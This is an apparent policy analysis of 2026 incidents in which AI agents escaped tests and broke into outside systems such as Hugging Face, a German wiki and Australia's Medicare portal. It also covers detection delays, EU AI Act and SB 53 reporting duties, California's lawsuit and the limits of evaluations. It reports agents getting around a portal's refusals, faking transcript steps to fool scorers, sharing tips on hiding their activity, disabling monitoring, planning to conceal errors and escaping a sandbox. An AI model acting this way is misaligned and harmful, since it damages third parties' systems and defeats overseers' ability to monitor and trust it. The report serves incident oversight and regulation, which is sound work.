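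Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. The same two people said company officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which would suggest July or August. But tbreak reports visits from OpenAI addresses on 21 June, and the agents' activity stopped the next day. Willison presumes OpenAI shut them down. If so, somebody at the company recognised the problem 41 days after the first attempted edit and 75 days before the public heard of it. Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents didn't tell senior officials, but there is no direct evidence of that. OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. It also disputes that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site were hacking.

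The traces had been on public pages for three months. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how people found more within hours once they knew what to look for. Reuters soon counted at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Few people watch sites like these. None of the owners replied to Reuters, so it isn't clear whether any of them had noticed the activity.

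### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline of what happened after discovery, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to place the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Some accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in UTC.

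The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then read public and non-public files on the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the refusals. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that government systems failed to detect any of this. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The information the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

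OpenAI found the break-in during a search of old records that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, and OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The company explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

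More delays followed. OpenAI sent the notice at 2:42 a.m. to a mailbox where the public can report security weaknesses, and described the subject as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email, and Albanese announced it on 24 September.

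The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. The government then took 14 days to read the email, check it and tell the public.

Even a strict reporting deadline would have left most of the delay in place. Under a 72-hour limit counted from 12 August, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. Under a 15-day limit, it would have waited up to 69 days. To shorten the delay much further, OpenAI would have had to find the incident sooner.

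A later Australian case followed this pattern. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June and obtained non-public historical data on bushfires. It told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Notification was much faster than before, but OpenAI still took at least 91 days to find the incident.

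The authorities also had to rely on a list that kept growing. On 24 September Albanese named three other public bodies whose sites the agents might have visited. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The news about the bushfire data came eight days later.

### Claude and Gemini

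Most of Anthropic's delay came before it started looking. The three break-ins during Irregular's tests dated from April onwards, but Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* confirms that Anthropic disclosed the break-ins that same month, so the review took about ten days at most. When it began, evidence of the earliest break-in had been in Anthropic's records for at least 11 weeks.

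Spot checks would probably not have found these cases. If we assume for simplicity that each of the three break-ins came from a single run, an inspector who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of drawing at least one of them. The inspector would have needed to read about 29,000 runs to have an even chance. When serious incidents are this rare, a developer has to examine nearly every run or have a good idea of where to look, and even Anthropic's full review missed the January break-in.

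Much less is known about Gemini. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) lists a Gemini model, along with Claude, among those that left a test environment and accessed real outside systems during tests run by an outside laboratory. Jose and Thomas mentioned a disclosure about Gemini on 24 September, so the case was public by then, but it is unclear when it began or who noticed it. They also mention incidents at Meta. Without dates, neither the Gemini case nor the Meta incidents can help estimate how long detection takes.

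### The delays compared

| Case | Start | First recognition | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July; precursors from 20 April | The break-in: Hugging Face, about 13–15 July (disputed). OpenAI's role: both companies, 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| DseWiki | 11 May (first attempt); 24 May (first edit) | Disputed: OpenAI, possibly 21 June; outside researchers, late August | Unknown | 4 September |
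| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September; read on 11 September | 24 September |
| Claude, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, after 21 July | After the review; exact date unknown | Late July |
| Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September |

The delays that follow from these dates, counted from the start of each incident, are:

| Case | To recognition | To notice | To publication |
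|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2–4 days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI | 9 days | 5 days by Hugging Face; 10 days by OpenAI |
| DseWiki | 41 days if OpenAI recognised it on 21 June; about 15 weeks for the researchers | Unknown | 116 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | 83 days | 97 days |
| Claude, earliest of the three | About 12–17 weeks | At least 12 weeks | About 12–17 weeks |
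| Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

How long OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing to Hugging Face depends on the starting point. It took 68 days from 13 May, when an agent first used an exposed Hugging Face token, and 91 days from the first file in the software store. The break-in itself went unrecognised at OpenAI for nine days. The longer figures measure how long OpenAI had signs of trouble without drawing the right conclusion.

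"Recognition" also covers different levels of understanding. DseWiki's moderator saw the agents' pages nine days after the first successful edit, sooner than anyone at OpenAI is known to have seen them. But the moderator reasonably took the pages for spam and handled them that way, which did not alert OpenAI, the only company that could have stopped the agents.

### How one discovery led to others

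Most of these discoveries trace back to a break-in that Hugging Face noticed and made public. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents and published the finding, which prompted Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI also searched its own records and found the Medicare and New South Wales cases. The Nightingale researchers were looking for rogue agents on the web a month after the news broke, and their report led other volunteers to look for more.

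This makes the record of 2026 less reassuring than if each incident had been discovered separately. If the Hugging Face attack had been harder to notice, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI might have found the attack anyway, since its own tool raised the alert of 19 July and its staff found the stolen credentials before they knew that they matched Hugging Face's case. But Anthropic had no such alert to prompt a search.

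Victims did not reliably detect the incidents. The Australian agency and two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing. Hugging Face has a professional security team and was targeted by hundreds of agents at once, which makes a break-in easier to detect. The only known way to discover the Medicare incident was through the developer's own logs.

### OpenAI's search of its old records

The search that uncovered the Medicare case covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI expects it to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Information Age describes the material as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found.

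OpenAI publishes some of what it finds. On 16 September it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended) and described six new cases from roughly the previous six months. In one, a model under development wrote itself hidden notes about concealing errors from users, including instructions to invent missing data. In another, an agent uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web source. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

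The figures of 19 cases and 100 organisations count different things, because one case can affect many organisations and some published cases affected nobody outside OpenAI. Neither figure measures how much of the 50 petabytes is still unread.

A search like this depends on accurate records, and the agents at Hugging Face had tried to change theirs. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show a command other than the one they had run. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some faked steps, all on a small scale. It also warned that its data was missing a small part of the relevant activity, and that there was so much to read that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Any large search of this kind is likely to face the same problem,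 and OpenAI has far more to read than METR did.

### The cases that nobody found

The incidents above are only the ones that somebody found. OpenAI cautions that its published cases don't show how often misaligned behaviour occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Agents that write on public wikis leave pages that a volunteer can read years later, and agents that attack a company with good security set off alarms. An agent that reads files on a poorly watched server leaves evidence mainly in its developer's logs, and the incident will stay unknown if the developer deletes those logs or never searches them.

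The large number of OpenAI cases is weak evidence that its agents behave worse than others. OpenAI was spending half a million dollars a day looking for such cases, and independent researchers were searching the web specifically for its agents. A developer that had the same problems but didn't look for them would have published no cases.

The delays in the table are probably also too short, because an incident enters the table only once somebody has found it, so the slowest discoveries are still missing. The January break-in by Claude took about seven months to find. An incident in June 2026 that took equally long would come to light only in January 2027, and until then the average delay for June would look shorter than it was. The table shows many incidents in May and June and fewer afterwards. Agents may have behaved better because OpenAI added restrictions over the summer, but there has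 also been less time to find the later incidents.

### Bad tests or uncontrolled agents?

Critics such as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf see these incidents as failures of test design rather than a loss of control. In their view, a developer is mostly to blame if it switches off a model's safeguards, asks it to hack and leaves it a way onto the internet.

OpenAI ran the July tests without its usual filters. Its software store gave many agents the same login and let them see traces of one another's work. Some of the tasks could not be solved. Anthropic's test machines were online when they should not have been.

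The argument is weaker for the other two OpenAI cases. The Medicare agent had been asked only to look up figures on medical spending, and it broke in after the portal refused its requests. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the DseWiki findings suggest rogue behaviour may not be limited to tests of hacking ability. Even in the Hugging Face case, METR found that some agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. A badly built test and an agent that ignores its limits can both be causes of the same break-in.

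If the main problem is test design, the easiest way for a developer to find trouble is to inspect the tests. Staff can list every test environment, try to reach the internet from inside each one, and set an alarm for any outgoing connection from a machine that should have none. They would not need to judge what an agent intends, and false alarms should be rare because no such connection is legitimate. The alarm would probably have exposed the faulty machines in Anthropic's tests before the first break-in. It would have been harder to set up at OpenAI, where the agents got out through a store that legitimately fetched software from outside.

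This kind of check would have found nothing wrong with the Medicare agent. The agent was supposed to be online, and visiting a government statistics site was a sensible part of its research. To catch it, a person or an automated monitor would have had to read its requests and notice when it stopped asking for data and started breaking in.

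## What have regulators learned and done under these laws?

By early December 2026, no regulator or court had found that a developer broke the law in any of the year's AI break-ins. The European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic and planning formal proceedings against both. California had sued OpenAI, but under older and more general laws than SB 53. Much of what the Commission and California knew came from the companies, and it is doubtful that the reporting duties required them to share it.

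### The Hugging Face case under the EU definition

The AI Act requires a report only if an incident leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms. The break-in at Hugging Face fits none of them well.

Nobody died or was injured, and the agents did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. If the agents copied personal data, that could conceivably breach EU rules on fundamental rights, because the EU treats data protection as one. But Fischer and Presta note that most of the known attacks exposed no personal data, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that other customers' models and datasets on the platform were unaffected.

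The best argument for a duty to report is probably that the attack harmed property, since Hugging Face had to spend money investigating it and replacing stolen credentials. It is hard to say whether that amounts to "serious harm", because the Act sets no minimum amount. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack.

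The Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fits the case better because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether it had to. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company has a reason to report even when it is unsure whether it must.

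The other break-ins are no easier to classify. DseWiki is a German site, so its connection with the EU is clear, but the harm was thousands of unwanted edits to a little-used wiki. The Medicare agent obtained non-public government files, but they contained aggregate statistics and the government was Australia's.

### Does the Act apply during testing?

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because the attack came from an unreleased model during an internal test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release.

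One weak point in this argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and an agent breaking into another company's servers is acting in the real world. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, not escapes. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it is unclear how the provision applies to a model that escapes a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" in such cases.

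The other weak point concerns the exemption for models that are not yet on the market. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If European customers could already use Sol when the attack began, OpenAI would struggle to claim the exemption for it. The exemption might still cover the unreleased model, which was behind most of the attack.

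The Commission has offered more than one answer. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". In October a Commission official quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico gave a different test. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. In December, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This third approach has some support in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that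 stem from developing a model. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks providers must address.

The answer affects what a developer must do about incidents before release. Suppose an agent running on an unreleased model tries to leave its sandbox and fails. If the Act applies only once a model affects the EU market, it does not require the developer to notice the attempt. If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the duties to evaluate the model and track serious incidents already apply. If the developer must assess the risks of its own research, the AI Office could ask whether it had foreseen an escape and prepared for one.

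The test based on market effects would do the least for detection. A developer's duties would begin only after containment had failed, so the Office would find it hard to fault the developer for not monitoring the evaluation before then. OpenAI had no misbehaviour monitors running on the evaluations where the July attack began, and this is the failure that a duty to look should address. No court has ruled on any of these readings.

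### The break-ins under SB 53

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. There is no sign that anyone was hurt because of stolen model weights, and the harm at Hugging Face was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53's loss-of-control category, developers must report an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California says OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those incidents killed or injured anyone, OpenAI did not have to report any of them under that category.

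The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena tested it against the Hugging Face attack in July and found three conditions, all of which an incident has to meet:

- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but perhaps they were only using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether they had tried to hide it.
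- The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack arguably met this condition, because ExploitGym measures hacking and OpenAI did not design it to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy. Greater hacking ability adds to the risk, but so do most improvements in AI models, and an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

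METR later found that some agents had faked steps in their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. However, the faking was small in scale and aimed at an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether fooling a scorer counts as subverting the developer's monitoring.

The catastrophic risk condition is still the main obstacle, though OpenAI's own statements could help anyone who argues that the attack met it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reported that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so an autonomous attack on a real company is the right kind of event, even if the harm was far too small to qualify.

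Another episode may fit the law's wording more closely. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. These agents clearly subverted monitoring, apparently outside any test of whether they would. But an agent can switch off a monitor without deceiving anyone, and the episode would still have to meet the catastrophic risk condition.

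| Case | Deception of the developer | Outside a test designed to elicit it | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable: some agents faked steps in transcripts | Probably | Disputed |
| DseWiki | Arguable: agents shared advice on hiding their activity | Probably | Doubtful |
| Medicare portal | Not known; the agent got around the portal's refusals, not OpenAI's controls | Yes | Doubtful |
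| Claude, three organisations | Not known | Probably | Doubtful |
| OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring | Arguable | Apparently | Unclear |

An incident has to meet all three conditions, and every row has at least one doubtful entry, so Fischer and Presta could write at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met all three. New York and Illinois have copied the four categories, so the same doubts will apply there from January.

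Arnold and Llerena also object that SB 53 doesn't require a report until the developer has determined that a model deceived it or that an incident shows greater risk. Determining this often takes a detailed investigation, and a report is supposed to give the authorities the information to start one.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces the gap to California's decision to adopt a narrower law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener told Pho that this was a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation.

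### What the European Commission heard and asked

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the summer's main incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission probably learned of that incident about a day before the public did. If OpenAI's notice counts as a report under the Code, it comfortably met the five-day deadline, which starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident. The break-in had ended about a week before the notice.

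The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and used them for the first time on 29 August, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The AI Office sent one set of formal requests about safety, which covered the security of models, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Another set dealt with copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, and the copyright questions to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as adding that the companies also received guidance on how outside evaluation should work. (Mondaq gives a higher number for the copyright requests, more than 30.)

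Accounts give different dates for what happened next. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays more of the Euronews report, saying that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg also dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to October. Virkkunen, however, told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November, after the companies had answered a more general request. The topics she listed in October matched those of the August requests, so some of the October coverage may describe letters the companies had received weeks earlier.

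Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), are the best official evidence so far of how much the EU's reporting duty reveals. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She thinks this is partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission's new questions asked how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe.

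Almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the authority with the strongest powers over these companies still had to ask for a basic count. The Act doesn't clearly require companies to report every incident they detect, so the problem wasn't simply that they refused to report. Some companies were also slow to tell anyone. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

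KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent two requests each to OpenAI and Anthropic and received answers on 24 November. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company broke the law, and the Commission has fined neither.

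### What a regulator can find out for itself

Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office compel a provider to hand over documents. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A company that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This power is most useful for learning what the company already knows. The Office could ask OpenAI who saw the agents' message board in May, what they wrote about it and why the tests continued. The power is much less useful for finding incidents that the company has missed. The Office could in principle demand the raw logs, but even OpenAI expects to need months to search them.

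If the documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. An evaluation could show, for instance, whether the research model behind the July attack would try to escape from a properly isolated sandbox, but it would reveal nothing about a visit to a government website in June. Evaluations therefore help mostly with detecting dangerous capabilities, and Europe still depends on companies' records to discover incidents.

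The Office can also interview people and inspect a company's premises, but Mondaq lists these as powers over AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as an application that a provider builds on its own model, and not as powers over models. The Office may therefore have to rely on written answers about an internal test of an unreleased model.

Experts disagree about whether the Office can restrict a model's availability once it finds a problem. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that the strongest measure it can take is a fine. A Mondaq article says the Office can restrict availability in serious cases. Even if it can, as Scannell points out, a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet.

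The European Commission has also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and one of the panel's main tasks is to alert the Office to systemic risks. An alert needs a simple majority and must state the relevant facts and the reasons for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, run evaluations and request changes from the provider. It can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, in which case the duties in Article 55 apply.

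The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and most work at universities, so they are well placed to judge whether a known behaviour is dangerous, but they don't regularly see developers' internal logs. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the Office if they think the provider has broken the Act. However, they generally see only models that are available to customers, and the July attack came mainly from a model that wasn't.

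#### Staff and access to models

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Of these, 34 worked in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. In an earlier parliamentary answer, Virkkunen gave figures of more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes her as saying that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

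About 40 specialists cover about ten companies with advanced models. A team that size can question a developer competently and test a few models, but it can't replace the developer's own monitoring. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, therefore argues that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

Until August, the Office also had no right to see the models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Office has been able to compel access since 2 August, but the spokesperson's statement in December suggests that it had not yet used this power in the break-in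 cases.

At the time of those talks, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly. The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Such institutes can learn a lot about what a model can do, sometimes before its release. But access to a model for testing doesn't include access to the developer's internal research records, which contain evidence of most of the 2026 incidents.

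Few governments are better prepared than the EU. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What California has learned

California's Office of Emergency Services has accepted reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026. The public can't tell how many developers have filed, if any, because individual reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that a very low number in that summary would be weak evidence of how often agents escaped control, and would be compatible with the 80 cases that OpenAI described to the attorney general.

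The state learned of those cases through an investigation. On 30 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena for information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Attorneys general in other states also want more information from the company and contend that it failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

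#### The missing risk tiers

The most specific public allegation of an SB 53 violation concerns a developer's duty to follow its own framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a possible violation of SB 53. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promised to give the model a risk tier from one to three in each area, and each tier commits the company to particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September,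 but it assigned no tiers in the reports it published with these models.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It did assess the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for hacking ability. The company calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer framework explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had just demonstrated.

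On the published facts, the allegation looks plausible but incomplete. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers without publishing them, and its internal records might settle that. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, so omitting loss of control could violate the law even if OpenAI had assessed that risk. No authority has announced a finding.

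An outsider could notice the gap by comparing two public documents, which is one advantage of requiring developers to follow a published framework. The comparison works only for promises whose results the developer has to publish. If OpenAI had promised to review its test logs every week and then skipped a month, the Midas Project would have had no way to know.

#### The lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or many people. Neither claim is under SB 53 itself.

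California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI's own technical report describes the alerts of June and July, so some of the underlying facts are not in dispute. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI's response to those alerts and its public assurances about safety were unlawful.

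NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI has provided little information about the 80 losses of control beyond their number. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks. It had published 19 cases of misaligned behaviour by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions.

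OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for tracking misaligned behaviour, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because OpenAI has searched its records and published the results on a larger scale than its competitors, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI ran the tests carelessly.

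The state is seeking a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $200,000 each. The $400,000 total is less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its old records. But a court might count violations quite differently, and the order or the surrendered profits could cost far more.

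The suit's main value for detection may be the evidence it produces. If the judge lets the case proceed, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath. That could reveal far more than the brief description that SB 53 requires in an incident report.

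## How reliably do evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities?

The risk tiers that OpenAI promised under SB 53 and most of the safety ratings that developers publish depend on evaluations. Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so a reassuring rating is only as reliable as the tests used to produce it.

### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation supports a safety decision in five steps:

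1. Choose a threat, such as an intruder who uses a model to take over a company's network.
2. Set a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer would need stronger safeguards or a delay.
3. Build tasks that a model can complete only if it has the ability.
4. Elicit the model's best performance by giving it good tools, enough time and repeated attempts.
5. Compare the result with the threshold and decide what to do.

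The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds two kinds of cyber task. The first, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, is a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack from a foothold provided by the testers. To elicit models' capabilities, AISI gives them access to the open internet and switches off some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*.

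In one round of tests, AISI gave each model ten attempts at a range. A new checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" six times and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" three times.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. At 95% confidence, six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and three in ten with a rate from 7% to 65%. The results therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at "The Last Ones". For safety, it matters more that both models could complete it. An attacker whose model succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts.

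AISI supplied scores, but developers usually set the thresholds and decide on the risk level. For example, OpenAI's recent system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that both models meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. AISI's scores above are for older models and played no part in that rating. OpenAI still released both models in November, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release, but it changes the question from whether the model is dangerous to whether the safeguards are good enough.

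### Weak elicitation

Testers can fail to get a model's best performance, and a determined user might later do better. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 when testing whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that elicitation was poor enough to undermine the company's confidence in the result, and that the company had no other test. He suggests treating future models as if they had the ability. This is cautious when a test is inconclusive, but a developer that always did it would restrict some harmless models.

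Time limits can also hide an ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent public posting, but after an hour the model found a flaw and got out. Earlier models had given up. If the testers had stopped every run after 30 minutes, the old and new models would have received the same score.

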